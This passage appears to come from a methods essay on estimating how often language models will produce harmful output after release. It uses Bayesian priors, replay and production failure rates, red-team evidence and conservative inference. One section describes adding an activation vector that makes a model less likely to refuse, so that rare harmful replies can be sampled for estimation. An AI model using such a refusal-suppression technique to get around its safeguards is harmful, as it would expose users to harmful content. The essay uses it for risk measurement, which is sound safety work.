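The adjustment can change a conclusion. Turner and colleagues reviewed trials of an injection that stops pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood from forming antibodies against the baby's blood. In one Swedish study, 2 of 529 treated women formed antibodies, compared with 10 of 645 controls from an earlier period. The odds ratio was 0.24 (95% interval 0.05 to 1.10). Allowing for the additive biases the four authors expected raised the odds ratio to 0.39 and the upper limit to 3.04.

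Means and spreads can also come from data. Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, used 866 trials from 64 meta-analyses to estimate how much weak randomization or blinding distorts a trial's result. They also asked 12 assessors for their opinions. For trials of a treatment against sepsis in premature babies, the median standard deviation of the bias was 0.09 based on the data and 0.16 based on the opinions. The data-based figure is only valid if biases in the new trials are *exchangeable* with those in the old ones, meaning that nothing known in advance suggests the new trials are more or less biased. Assessors don't need that assumption because they can judge the particular trial.

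The closest medical parallel to learning from past releases is a method for trials that have no control group and take their controls from hospital records instead. In *A meta-analytic framework to adjust for bias in external control studies*, Incerti, Bretscher and colleagues (2021) took 14 older lung cancer trials that did have control groups, built a second, external control group for each from patient records, and compared the two. On average, the trial controls died at 0.907 times the rate of the external ones, with ratios between 0.543 and 1.586 in individual trials. For a new trial, the method draws a bias from the distribution estimated from these comparisons and subtracts it from the log of the estimated treatment effect. In simulations with four to nine reference studies, the adjusted estimates were about right on average, but their intervals were somewhat too wide, especially with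 fewer studies.

### An estimate from two OpenAI releases

A developer can do the same with replay forecasts and production rates. Williams and colleagues list both for nine categories of harmful content in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They made these forecasts retrospectively, but from conversations that all predate GPT-5.4's release. The table gives failures per 100,000 turns:

| Category | GPT-5.1 replay | GPT-5.1 production | Ratio | GPT-5.2 replay | GPT-5.2 production | Ratio |
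|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 38.6 | 70.4 | 1.82 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 1.92 |
| Violence | 10.5 | 11.3 | 1.08 | 5.6 | 11.4 | 2.04 |
| Sexual content | 65.0 | 53.0 | 0.82 | 37.8 | 88.7 | 2.35 |
| Hate | 20.2 | 38.0 | 1.88 | 27.6 | 17.8 | 0.64 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 4.6 | 9.4 | 2.04 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 0.73 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 14.3 | 19.7 | 1.38 | 6.2 | 24.9 | 4.02 |
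| Self-harm | 6.2 | 5.5 | 0.89 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 3.85 |
| Help with nonviolent wrongdoing | 21.3 | 23.6 | 1.11 | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.59 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.54 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.62 |

The logs of the 18 ratios have a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.59. Replay therefore tended to underestimate the deployment rate, which was typically 1.38 times the replay rate. A forecaster who knew this would have multiplied the next replay result by that factor. Giving each category its own factor has little support, because harassment was the only category in which replay missed by a similar amount both times.

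Some of the spread is sampling noise. Even if replay were perfect, the two counts in each pair would differ by chance, and the log of a count of K failures has a variance of about 1/K. The paper doesn't give the replay counts, but its smoothed rates correspond to whole numbers of failures if each replay covered about 186,000 turns, in which case each extremism forecast is based on two failures. Averaged over the 18 pairs, chance in the replay counts adds about 0.10 to the variance. Chance in the production counts adds another 0.08, assuming one graded turn in each of the roughly 200,000 conversations per model. Incerti and colleagues also separate real spread from sampling noise by treating each study's observed variance as the sum of the two.

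The observed variance is 0.354. Subtracting 0.185 of noise leaves 0.169, a real spread of 0.41. That figure depends heavily on three pairs with only two replayed failures each, and leaving them out gives 0.48. The production noise may also be overstated, because the graders probably covered more than 200,000 turns. OpenAI reports an extremism rate of 0.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5, which would be only 0.2 failures in 200,000 turns. A real spread of about 0.45 is a reasonable estimate.

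This estimate is also uncertain. The raw spread was 0.34 for GPT-5.1 and 0.80 for GPT-5.2. If all 18 pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the raw spread would run from 0.45 to 0.89, but pairs from the same release share a pipeline, a grader and a month of traffic, so the true uncertainty is larger. The pairs also cover only harmful content, not misaligned behavior such as lying about tools. I think an analyst could reasonably keep the raw figure of 0.6 to allow for these limitations.

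The same calculation works for other forecasts. Excluding extremism, where the adversarial suite never recorded a failure, the raw spread is 0.60 for replay and 0.62 for carrying over the previous model's production rate. It is 0.65 for the adversarial suite when each category has its own conversion factor, based on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Estimating each factor from only three releases adds error, which raises the suite's effective spread for a new release to about 0.75. On this evidence, a well-calibrated suite predicts production rates somewhat less well than replay but still has some value.

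### How many failures the test is worth

The spread determines how much a test result can contribute. Suppose the test found K failures. Chance gives the log of the test failure rate a variance of about 1/K, and the difference δ adds σ². A Gamma prior worth K_eff failures has a log-scale variance of about 1/K_eff. Setting the two equal gives

1/K_eff = 1/K + σ²

However many failures the test finds, K_eff can't exceed 1/σ².

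| Failures in the test | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.45 | σ = 0.6 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 8.1 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 10.7 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| No limit | 11.1 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

With a spread of 0.6, a replay test is worth at most about three failures. This approximation is rough for counts this small. Matching the Gamma distribution on the ordinary scale gives a cap of 2.3, and matching it on the log scale gives 3.2. The σ in the formula should be the spread after subtracting noise, because 1/K already accounts for chance in the new test. Using the raw 0.6 counts some of the noise twice, which makes the result more cautious.

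Turner and colleagues made a similar conversion to show readers how much information a bias removes. In a trial with 10 events in each arm, a bias with a standard deviation equal to a factor of 1.4 leaves the equivalent of 6.1 events per arm, and a factor of two leaves 2.9. These losses are smaller than the formula above gives because a comparison of two arms has twice the sampling variance of a single arm.

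Suppose a replay test finds 30 failures in 100,000 turns. With the 18-pair estimates, the median forecast for deployment is 30 × 1.38, or 41 per 100,000. The log-scale variance is 1/30 + 0.36 = 0.39, which gives a 95% interval of 12 to 141. With a spread of 0.45 instead of 0.6, the interval would be 16 to 107. Treating the test rate as the deployment rate would give an interval of about 20 to 43.

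When the mean difference is zero, this model matches the power prior. For rare failures, Reznik's formula penalizes a rate ratio r by 2(r − 1 − ln r). With r = e^δ, this becomes 2(e^δ − 1 − δ), which is close to δ² when δ is small. If δ has mean zero, the average of δ² is σ², which gives the formula for K_eff. At σ = 0.6, the exact penalty gives a cap of 2.5 failures, compared with 2.8 under the approximation.

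Röver and Friede (2026), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, give the matching exponent for normal distributions. In the notation used here, it is

a0 = 1/(1 + Kσ²)

For 30 failures and a spread of 0.6, the exponent is 0.085, and 0.085 × 30 gives the same 2.5 failures as the table.

The two approaches give different results when tests are biased in a known direction, because a power prior has to discount for the bias as well as the spread. With a mean difference of 0.32 and a spread of 0.6, the power prior's cap falls to about 1.5 failures. The log-ratio model corrects for the bias, so its cap stays at 2.8, provided that the tests err in the same direction for the next release as they did for the last two.

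### Meta-analytic-predictive priors

An analyst who has production rates from earlier releases but no test worth converting can use a *meta-analytic-predictive prior*. The analyst models each release's log failure rate as a draw from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, estimates m and τ from the earlier releases, and uses the predictive distribution for the next release's log failure rate as the prior. Medical statisticians build such priors from the control groups of earlier trials.

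For hateful content, the production rates were 11.4 per 100,000 for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1 and 17.8 for GPT-5.2. Their geometric mean is 19.8. If the analyst knew τ was 0.6, the 95% interval for the next release would be 5 to 77. Estimating τ from the three rates alone widens the interval to between 1 and about 410, because three rates are too few to estimate their spread precisely. The method also doesn't account for anything new about the next model.

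Medical researchers can often take a value for τ from past meta-analyses. In *Meta-analysis with a single study*, van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman (2025) estimated how much treatment effects vary between studies, using 18,368 trials from 1,635 meta-analyses. They then simulated a similar collection and estimated each treatment's average effect from a single trial. Nominal 95% intervals that ignored variation between studies contained the average effect only 82% of the time, and only 63% of the time when the trial's result was statistically significant. Using the estimated distributions as priors raised these figures to 93% and 94%, respectively. AI developers would need matched results from many more releases to set τ this way.

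Röver and Friede show that the method still works with a single earlier study. If that study has estimate y₁ and standard error s₁, the prior for the next one has mean y₁ and, for a given τ, variance

s₁² + 2τ²

The term τ² appears twice because both studies deviate from the shared mean, so the difference between them has variance 2τ². This variance corresponds to σ² in the log-ratio model. A σ of 0.6 therefore gives a τ of about 0.42.

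A single study contains no information about τ, so the analyst has to supply a distribution for it. Röver and Friede often use a half-normal distribution, the positive half of a bell curve centered on zero. In their example from a rare kidney disease, a scale of 0.5 gives a 95% interval that extends by a factor of 5.6 on either side of the estimate. Halving the scale reduces the factor to 3.1, and doubling it raises the factor to 24. Even a large study can be heavily discounted. With a scale of 0.25, a heart failure trial of 3,445 patients counts as only 399 patients in the analysis of its successor.

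For the replay test with 30 failures in 100,000 turns, a half-normal prior on τ with scale 0.5 gives an interval of about 6 to 145 per 100,000. The center stays at 30 because a test's bias can't be estimated from that test alone. Averaging over τ also gives the prior heavier tails than a normal distribution, so real counts far from the forecast shift the estimate more.

### Robust mixture priors

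A spread describes misses of ordinary size, but it works poorly for the occasional test that has almost nothing to do with deployment. Under the 18-pair estimates, a miss as large as the 21-fold one on calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 would have less than a one in 300,000 chance of occurring.

A *robust mixture prior* allows for this explicitly:

prior(θ) = w × informative(θ) + (1 − w) × vague(θ)

The informative component comes from the test data, after any conversion and discounting. The vague component is what the analyst would believe if the tests proved irrelevant, and w is the weight on the informative one. Once real counts arrive, each component updates as usual and the weight changes too. The odds w/(1 − w) are multiplied by the probability that the informative component gave to the observed count, divided by the probability that the vague component gave to it. For a Beta(a, b) component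 and y failures in n turns, that probability is

C(n, y) × B(a + y, b + n − y) / B(a, b)

where C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose y turns out of n, and B is the beta function.

As an example, a mixture prior could give 80% weight to an informative component and 20% to a vague one. The informative component, Beta(5, 9,995), is equivalent to observing five failures and has a mean of 50 per 100,000. The vague component, Beta(0.5, 499.5), has a mean of 100 per 100,000 and a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 500. The chance of a rate above 200 per 100,000 is about 1 in 59,000 under the informative component alone, but 3% under the mixture. The higher figure better reflects the uncertainty when a developer has a short record of forecasts.

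Suppose the first 10,000 turns produce 20 failures, four times the expected number. This count had a probability of 0.0003 under the informative component and 0.010 under the vague one. The odds in favour of the informative component therefore fall from 4 to about 0.12, and its weight drops from 80% to 11%. The posterior mean is 188 failures per 100,000 turns, close to the observed 200. Without the vague component, the posterior mean would have been 125.

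The weight means little by itself, however. A flat Beta(1, 1) looks like a more cautious vague component, but it spreads its probability evenly over every count from 0 to 10,000. It therefore gives 20 failures a probability of only 0.0001, less than the informative component does, and the weight on the mistaken forecast rises to 93%. The table shows the weight on the informative component after different counts:

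| Failures in 10,000 turns | Beta(0.5, 499.5), starting weight 80% | Beta(1, 1), starting weight 80% | Beta(1, 1), starting weight 2.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 15 | 49% | 99% | 50% |
| 20 | 11% | 93% | 8% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 5% | under 0.1% |

A weight of 2.6% with the flat component has much the same effect as a weight of 80% with the narrower one. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for normal and Beta mixtures. In its simulated trial, a weight of 50% with a vague component carrying as much information as one patient gave almost the same power as a weight of 11% with a component carrying 1/64 as much. If the analyst fixes the prior weight and keeps widening the vague component, the posterior weight on the informative component approaches 100% whatever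 the data show, an effect known as Lindley's paradox. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2025) also found that the effect of the weight depends strongly on the vague component's width and center.

Ratta and colleagues therefore advise asking experts what result would leave them evenly split on whether the old data apply, and calculating the weight from the answer, rather than asking how relevant they think the old data are. In the example, someone who would be undecided after 15 failures in 10,000 turns should choose a weight of 80% with the narrower component or 2.6% with the flat one.

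They also recommend making the vague component extremely wide and choosing its weight to match. This suits a trial, where the data arrive before the decision, but not a release. Before any real counts exist, a 2.6% weight on the informative component would leave 97% of the prior on the vague component, whose mean failure rate is 50%. Even if the informative component had a weight of 80%, the vague component would raise the prior mean to 10%. For a release decision, the vague component has to be a believable forecast by itself, such as a wide distribution around the failure rates of earlier models.

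The choice among these forms depends mostly on what records the developer has:

| Situation | Form to use | What the analyst supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test set and no earlier release to compare it with | Single-study meta-analytic-predictive prior, or a power prior with a0 = 1/(1 + Kσ²) | A spread, from judgment or from similar tests elsewhere | Can't correct a bias |
| Matched test and production rates from several releases | Log-ratio model | A prior for the spread, if releases are few | Assumes that the next release will miss as earlier ones did |
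| Production rates from several releases but no usable test | Meta-analytic-predictive prior | A prior for the variation between releases | Ignores what is new about the model |
| Suspicion that the test may be irrelevant | Robust mixture, with any of the above as the informative component | A vague component that is plausible for real traffic, and a weight chosen to go with it | Before release, the vague component largely determines the chance of a very high rate |

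## Setting a prior when the tests found no failures

Tests for the most severe harms, such as detailed help with a chemical weapon, often find no failures. Analysts usually start from an observed failure rate when they discount and convert test results, but here that rate is zero. The real rate is presumably higher, and an analyst's estimate of it depends heavily on the initial prior.

### What different vague priors imply

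If a model passes 10,000 independent trials, the Jeffreys prior gives a posterior of Beta(0.5, 10,000.5), and the uniform prior gives Beta(1, 10,001). Another common choice is the *log-uniform prior*, which gives every tenfold range of rates the same probability, so a rate between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 is as likely as one between 1% and 10%. This prior needs a lower limit on the rate, because without one, a test with no failures would put all the probability at zero, and the analyst would conclude that the model never fails.

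The table compares the posteriors. The 95% upper bound is the rate that has a 95% probability of being above the true one.

| Initial prior | Mean, per 100,000 | 95% upper bound, per 100,000 | Chance of no failures in the next million turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10.0 | 30.0 | 1% |
| Jeffreys | 5.0 | 19.2 | 10% |
| Log-uniform, down to 1 in a million | 2.5 | 10.5 | 5% |
| Log-uniform, down to 1 in a billion | 0.9 | 5.1 | 58% |
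| Log-uniform, down to 1 in a trillion | 0.6 | 3.1 | 74% |

The upper bounds differ by a factor of ten, and the chances of a million turns without a failure differ even more. Ten thousand trials can't distinguish a rate of 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, because both would almost certainly produce no failures. A developer who worries about even one failure needs to know which rate applies, and can judge that only from the prior.

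Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a prior distribution chosen for mathematical convenience adds assumptions the analyst may have no reason to hold. These assumptions hardly matter when there is plenty of data, but they can determine the result when there are few or no failures.

The uniform prior is the easiest to defend for a published bound because it nearly reproduces the classical *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/n after n trials with no failures. If the true failure rate were higher than that, n trials would all pass less than 5% of the time, whatever the prior. Kaur gives the bound for 520 prompts with no failures, the size of AdvBench, as 0.57%, or one in 174.

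All of these figures assume independent trials. If every reply passes, nothing varies, so the analyst can't estimate the correlation between replies to the same prompt and has to take it from other models that did fail. With 100 replies to each of 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, for example, the 10,000 trials would count as about 198 independent ones, and the uniform prior's upper bound would rise from 0.03% to 1.5%.

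### Discounting a clean result

A power prior with an exponent of 0.1 gives 10,000 clean trials the weight of 1,000. Under the Jeffreys prior, this raises the upper bound from 1.9 to 19 and the mean from 0.5 to 5 failures in 10,000.

Discounting usually leaves the center of the prior roughly in place because the observed failure rate keeps it there. When the tests found no failures, nothing does, so dividing the exposure by ten moves the whole distribution up by a factor of ten, exactly as a rate ratio of 10 would.

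To choose the exponent, the analyst can estimate how many times higher the deployment failure rate might plausibly be than the test failure rate, and use one over that number. In OpenAI's replay forecasts for GPT-5.4, the deployment rate was more than ten times the forecast in only one of 20 categories. An exponent of 0.1 is therefore cautious for a replay test.

Passing 10,000 prompts in an adversarial suite doesn't necessarily count as 600,000 or more clean production turns, even though OpenAI's suite overstated most production rates at least 60-fold. Those ratios come from categories in which the suite found failures. A suite that a model always passes may lack the prompts that cause the failure, as OpenAI's extremism prompts apparently did.

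A clean result is even weaker evidence if the developer used the same prompts to find and fix failures. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often a system will fail in use. It cites a study by Adams of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. The number of problems a red team has fixed is therefore a poor guide to the remaining failure rate, and rerunning the same prompts mostly shows that the fixes work.

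### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur treats a clean result as evidence for choosing between two possible failure rates, one high and one low. After n clean trials, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − p_high)/(1 − p_low)]^n

Multiplying the odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio near 0 nearly rules out the higher rate.

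A run of 520 prompts with no failures is 0.77 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely before the test would still give the higher one a probability of 44%. It would take 1,386 prompts with no failures to halve the odds of the higher rate. If the two rates were 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, it would take 138,629.

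Kaur uses *evidential ceiling* for the most that one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. When two failure rates are compared and one is half the other, a perfect score on 100,000 tests can't halve the odds in favor of the higher rate if it is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The choice of half matters little, because comparing the higher rate with a model that never fails would lower this threshold only to about 0.7 in 100,000.

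Halving the odds is also a low standard for a severe harm. Kaur derives a stricter one from how bad each mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and the odds start out even. The likelihood ratio then has to fall to 0.01. That takes 915 clean trials if the failure rate in question is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Ordinary benchmarks are therefore large enough for common failures but far too small for rare ones. The largest of the eight suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

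When failures are common, a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If a test uses 520 prompts to compare failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run divides the odds in favor of the higher rate by about 14. A single failure also favors the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five failures on average. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run divides the odds by only 1.3, while a single failure multiplies them by 1.5.

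The same formula applies to a red-team campaign, using its success rates against unsafe and safe reference models. If the red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single clean campaign, meaning one that finds no failures, divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and safe models on 0.05%. If the red team instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, five clean campaigns provide slightly less evidence than one campaign does at the 10% rate, because its attacks work almost as well on safe models as on unsafe ones.

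These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. The rate for safe models is harder to estimate. When there is no good estimate, Kaur suggests using an upper limit, which understates the value of a clean result.

A clean campaign shouldn't add to the exposure in a Beta or Gamma prior, because nobody knows how many ordinary turns it represents. It can instead change the weights in a mixture prior. If the analyst starts with a 20% weight on the component in which the model has a serious weakness, and a campaign would come back clean 10% of the time with that weakness and 90% of the time without it, one clean campaign reduces the weight to 2.7%.

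### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt can have a small chance of producing a harmful reply even if every observed reply was fine. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely reply, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 random replies per request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer.

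Drawing that many replies takes a lot of compute, so they developed a shortcut that applies importance weighting to replies instead of prompts. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations that makes it less likely to refuse. They then draw replies from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. The average weight over all the replies, with harmless ones counting as zero, estimates the original model's failure probability.

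The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. But the comparison excluded requests for which the 10,000 ordinary replies contained no failures, so it doesn't directly check the method's much smaller estimates. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but most outside evaluators don't.

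Each estimate applies to replies to one exact prompt, and small changes in wording can change it greatly. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated failure probability was about 1 in 8 million, but one of 25 plain rewordings raised it to 28%. An analyst who wants a deployment failure rate therefore has to average over the wordings that users choose.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address the variation between prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate each prompt's failure probability in a small test, then use the highest estimates to predict the highest failure probability in a much larger set of prompts. Their method relies on a pattern in the upper tail, where the logarithm of the highest failure probability shrinks in magnitude by a roughly constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

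Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a failure probability of 10^−8, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^−6. Testing ten times as many prompts multiplied the exponent by 0.75. If that pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts would have a failure probability of 10^−4.5, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10^−3.4, or 4 in 10,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to transformed probabilities for the ten riskiest prompts.

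They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, forecasts were within that range 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When based on 1,000 requests, forecasts of the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

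Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts of the worst prompt's failure probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5.

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They forecast what would happen if the same test were a hundred times larger. A model wrote the test requests, and the result could be different if users ask for different things or attackers adapt to the deployed model's refusals.

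Outside evaluators can estimate the probability of failure from a model's replies alone. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from random numbers and score the severity of each reply. They keep the prompts that produce the most severe replies, generate variations on them, and repeat. If they keep a tenth of the prompts in each of three rounds, and a fifth of the final set crosses the failure threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long replies. But the estimates apply to their artificial prompts, and they warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

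To use any of these results in a deployment prior, the analyst has to weight them by how often each kind of request occurs in real traffic. Suppose 1 in 100,000 turns contains a request for help with a dangerous substance, and the model fails on an average of 1 in 1,000 such requests. These requests then cause a failure in 1 in 100 million turns. This calculation uses the average failure probability because the highest one shows only how likely the model is to fail on a single prompt.

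### Conservative Bayesian inference

An analyst may have some confidence in a model but be unable to justify a full prior distribution. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial belief, such as being 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Expert elicitation can supply the 80%. Infinitely many priors are consistent with this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favorable conclusion.

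That prior depends on the claim the analyst wants to support. Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most 2 in 1,000, and the tests found no failures. The least favorable prior then has only two possible rates:

- It places the 80% at exactly 1 in 1,000. This is the highest rate the belief allows, so clean tests support it as weakly as possible.
- It places the other 20% just above 2 in 1,000, where the claim is false but clean tests take longest to rule the rate out.

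Updating this prior in the usual way after n clean tests gives a confidence in the claim of

0.8(1 − 0.001)^n / [0.8(1 − 0.001)^n + 0.2(1 − 0.002)^n]

After 1,000 clean tests, this is 92%, and reaching 95% takes about 1,560. But no number of clean tests can support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, because the stated belief allows the entire 80% probability to be on a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000.

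Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In the example, a company has designed its cars to be a hundred times safer than human drivers and wants to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. The conservative method requires only 69 million if the company starts out 90% sure that the cars meet the design goal, but 476 million if it starts out 10% sure. The two approaches require about the same distance when the initial confidence is around 50%.

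This result assumes that the miles are independent of each other. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for some doubt about independence. A long run without failures might only mean that all the tests were easy, or that the test procedure misses failures. In one of their examples, an assessor is 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000.

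Suppose this assessor also has a 1% suspicion that the test outcomes are positively correlated. Under the least favorable prior, confidence in the claim rises to about 98% after 55,000 clean tests, then falls to 79% after 300,000 and to less than 1% after a million. It falls because correlation becomes the better explanation for the clean record, even though it seemed unlikely at first. A system that failed once in 100,000 uses would probably fail about ten times in a million independent tests, whereas perfectly correlated tests could all pass no matter how many were run.

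Confidence doesn't collapse in this way if the software might have no faults at all, but clean tests can still fail to raise it. An assessor who is 70% sure that the software is faultless, and at least 30% suspicious that the tests are correlated, will remain 70% confident however many clean tests follow. Salako and Zhao conclude that assessors need enough confidence before testing starts, and evidence against the pessimistic explanations. For a language model, that evidence could include checking that the grader catches planted failures and that the test prompts can make other models fail. Because self-driving cars rely on machine learning, Salako and Zhao doubt that anyone could expect their software to be faultless, and the same doubt applies to language models.

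Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extend the method to cars tested in one city and deployed in another. The change of city resembles the move from pre-release tests to real use. The company is still 90% sure that the cars meet the design goal in the first city, where they have driven 69 million miles without a death. If it is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous, it needs another 19 million miles without a death there. If it is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than it would have needed to make the same claim about the first city.

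Before release, there is no deployment data, which limits the confidence that testing can provide. If θ is the initial confidence that the system meets its goal in testing, and φ is the confidence that it will do no worse in deployment, the paper's formula implies that confidence in the deployed system cannot exceed (θ + φ − 1)/θ. With θ at 90% and φ at 80%, the limit is 78%.

For language models, φ could be much lower. More than half of GPT-5.4's failure rates were higher in production than in the replay forecast. A belief that the deployment rate is at most ten times the test rate would be easier to defend, because this was true for 19 of the 20 categories. To use this belief, the analyst divides the test exposure by ten, then states both the goal and the claim as deployment rates.

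### Ranges of priors for language models

Applying conservative inference to language models is still mostly a proposal. *Reliability is a user-specific property* lists conservative inference among the methods traditional software engineering already offers, but presents a research agenda rather than a tested procedure. The main difficulty it identifies is that failures, users and tasks are harder to define for a chatbot than for a reactor's shutdown system.

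Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have tested a milder alternative on language models. They use *imprecise probability*, in which the analyst specifies a range for each parameter of the prior and reports the resulting range of conclusions. For zero failures in 10,000 trials, a simple version would vary the first parameter of a Beta prior from 0.5 to 1, which gives 95% upper bounds on the failure rate from 19 to 30 per 100,000.

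Their full model also shares information between related kinds of task. Coding in Python and C++ would share one distribution of success rates, while law would have a separate one. The estimate for a task with few trials then also uses results from similar tasks, which could help when a severe category has only a handful of tests. The result is less pessimistic than conservative inference because it covers only priors within a chosen family, so it gives no guarantee for priors outside that family. For example, the range from 19 to 30 excludes every log-uniform result in the first table.

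### Whether worst-case priors are too pessimistic

Nobody believes that a model's failure rate must be one of two exact numbers. Conservative inference can also require far more evidence once failures occur. In Zhao and colleagues' example with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to support a claim that standard vague priors would support after about 6.4 billion. A developer who followed the method strictly might never be able to release anything.

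They reply that the method isn't always more pessimistic, as in the 69-million-mile example, and that an assessor can use a disappointing result to identify missing beliefs. If the assessor has evidence for another belief, such as a 50% chance that the rate is below some lower value, adding it can make the result less pessimistic. This is a reasonable defense of using the method as a check. If a Jeffreys prior supports release and the least favorable prior doesn't, the decision depends on the assumed shape of the prior, and the developer should be able to justify that shape.

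The least favorable prior is less suitable as the forecast itself. It allows only two failure rates, so counts after release could never lead the analyst to a third. It also depends on what the analyst is estimating. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for one purpose, such as a confidence bound, can give too optimistic an answer for another, such as the expected failure rate. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive separate worst cases for the probability that software will run without failure. To predict counts and update the prediction each week, an analyst still needs an ordinary Beta or Gamma prior, and can use the conservative calculation to test any bound taken from it.

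## Eliciting the prior or the discount from experts

Several of the methods above need a number that can't be estimated from counts. For example, a developer with one test set and no earlier release has to choose the spread of the rate ratio, and conservative Bayesian inference starts from a stated degree of belief. If a suite has no usable conversion, the whole prior may have to come from people who know the model and its users. Statisticians call turning such knowledge into probabilities *elicitation*.

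Where matched rates from earlier releases give the spread, experts can focus on what is new in this release, such as an added tool or a different group of customers. Their judgment matters most for agents, where matched counts are scarce, and for severe failures that have never appeared in tests or production.

### What to ask for

An analyst could ask experts for any of four quantities:

| Quantity | A question that gets at it | Main difficulty |
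|---|---|---|
| Deployment failure rate | Of the first 100,000 conversations, how many will the grader flag? | Few people have a feel for very small rates |
| Rate ratio | If a huge replay test found 40 failures per 100,000, how many would real use bring? | The expert has to imagine a test result |
| Discount exponent | What fraction of a real conversation is each test trial worth? | The right answer depends on the size of the test |
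| Mixture weight | How likely is it that the test is relevant at all? | The answer means little without the vague component |

The first two questions are about counts, which people will eventually observe, unlike an exponent. Experts can compare these counts with ones they remember from earlier releases, and the analyst can check the answers later.

Suppose a test found 300 failures, and an expert who is asked how far to trust it says "about half". If that answer is read as an exponent of a0 = 0.5, the formula a0 = 1/(1 + Kσ²) with K = 300 gives a spread σ of 0.058. The expert has then apparently claimed 95% confidence that the deployment failure rate is within 12% of the test rate. If the test had found only three failures, the same answer would allow a factor of three either way, and the expert probably has neither claim in mind.

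Mixture weights have a similar problem, which is why Ratta and colleagues ask instead what result would leave the expert undecided.

When there is a usable test, it is usually best to ask experts for the rate ratio. An expert who estimates the failure rate after seeing the test results has already used them, so combining that estimate with the test data would count them twice. The question should also describe an imaginary test so large that chance plays no part. Otherwise the expert will include sampling noise in the answer, and the analyst will add it again later.

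Azzolina, Berchialla and colleagues (2021), in *Prior Elicitation for Use in Clinical Trial Design and Analysis*, report that people find quantiles easier to give than means and standard deviations. Suppose an expert considers a replay rate of 40 per 100,000 and gives a median of 50 for real use, with a 5% chance of a rate below 15 and a 5% chance of one above 170. The typical rate ratio is then 50/40, or 1.25. The spread is

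σ = (ln 170 − ln 15) / (2 × 1.645) = 0.74

which means that the test can count as at most 1/σ², or 1.8 failures.

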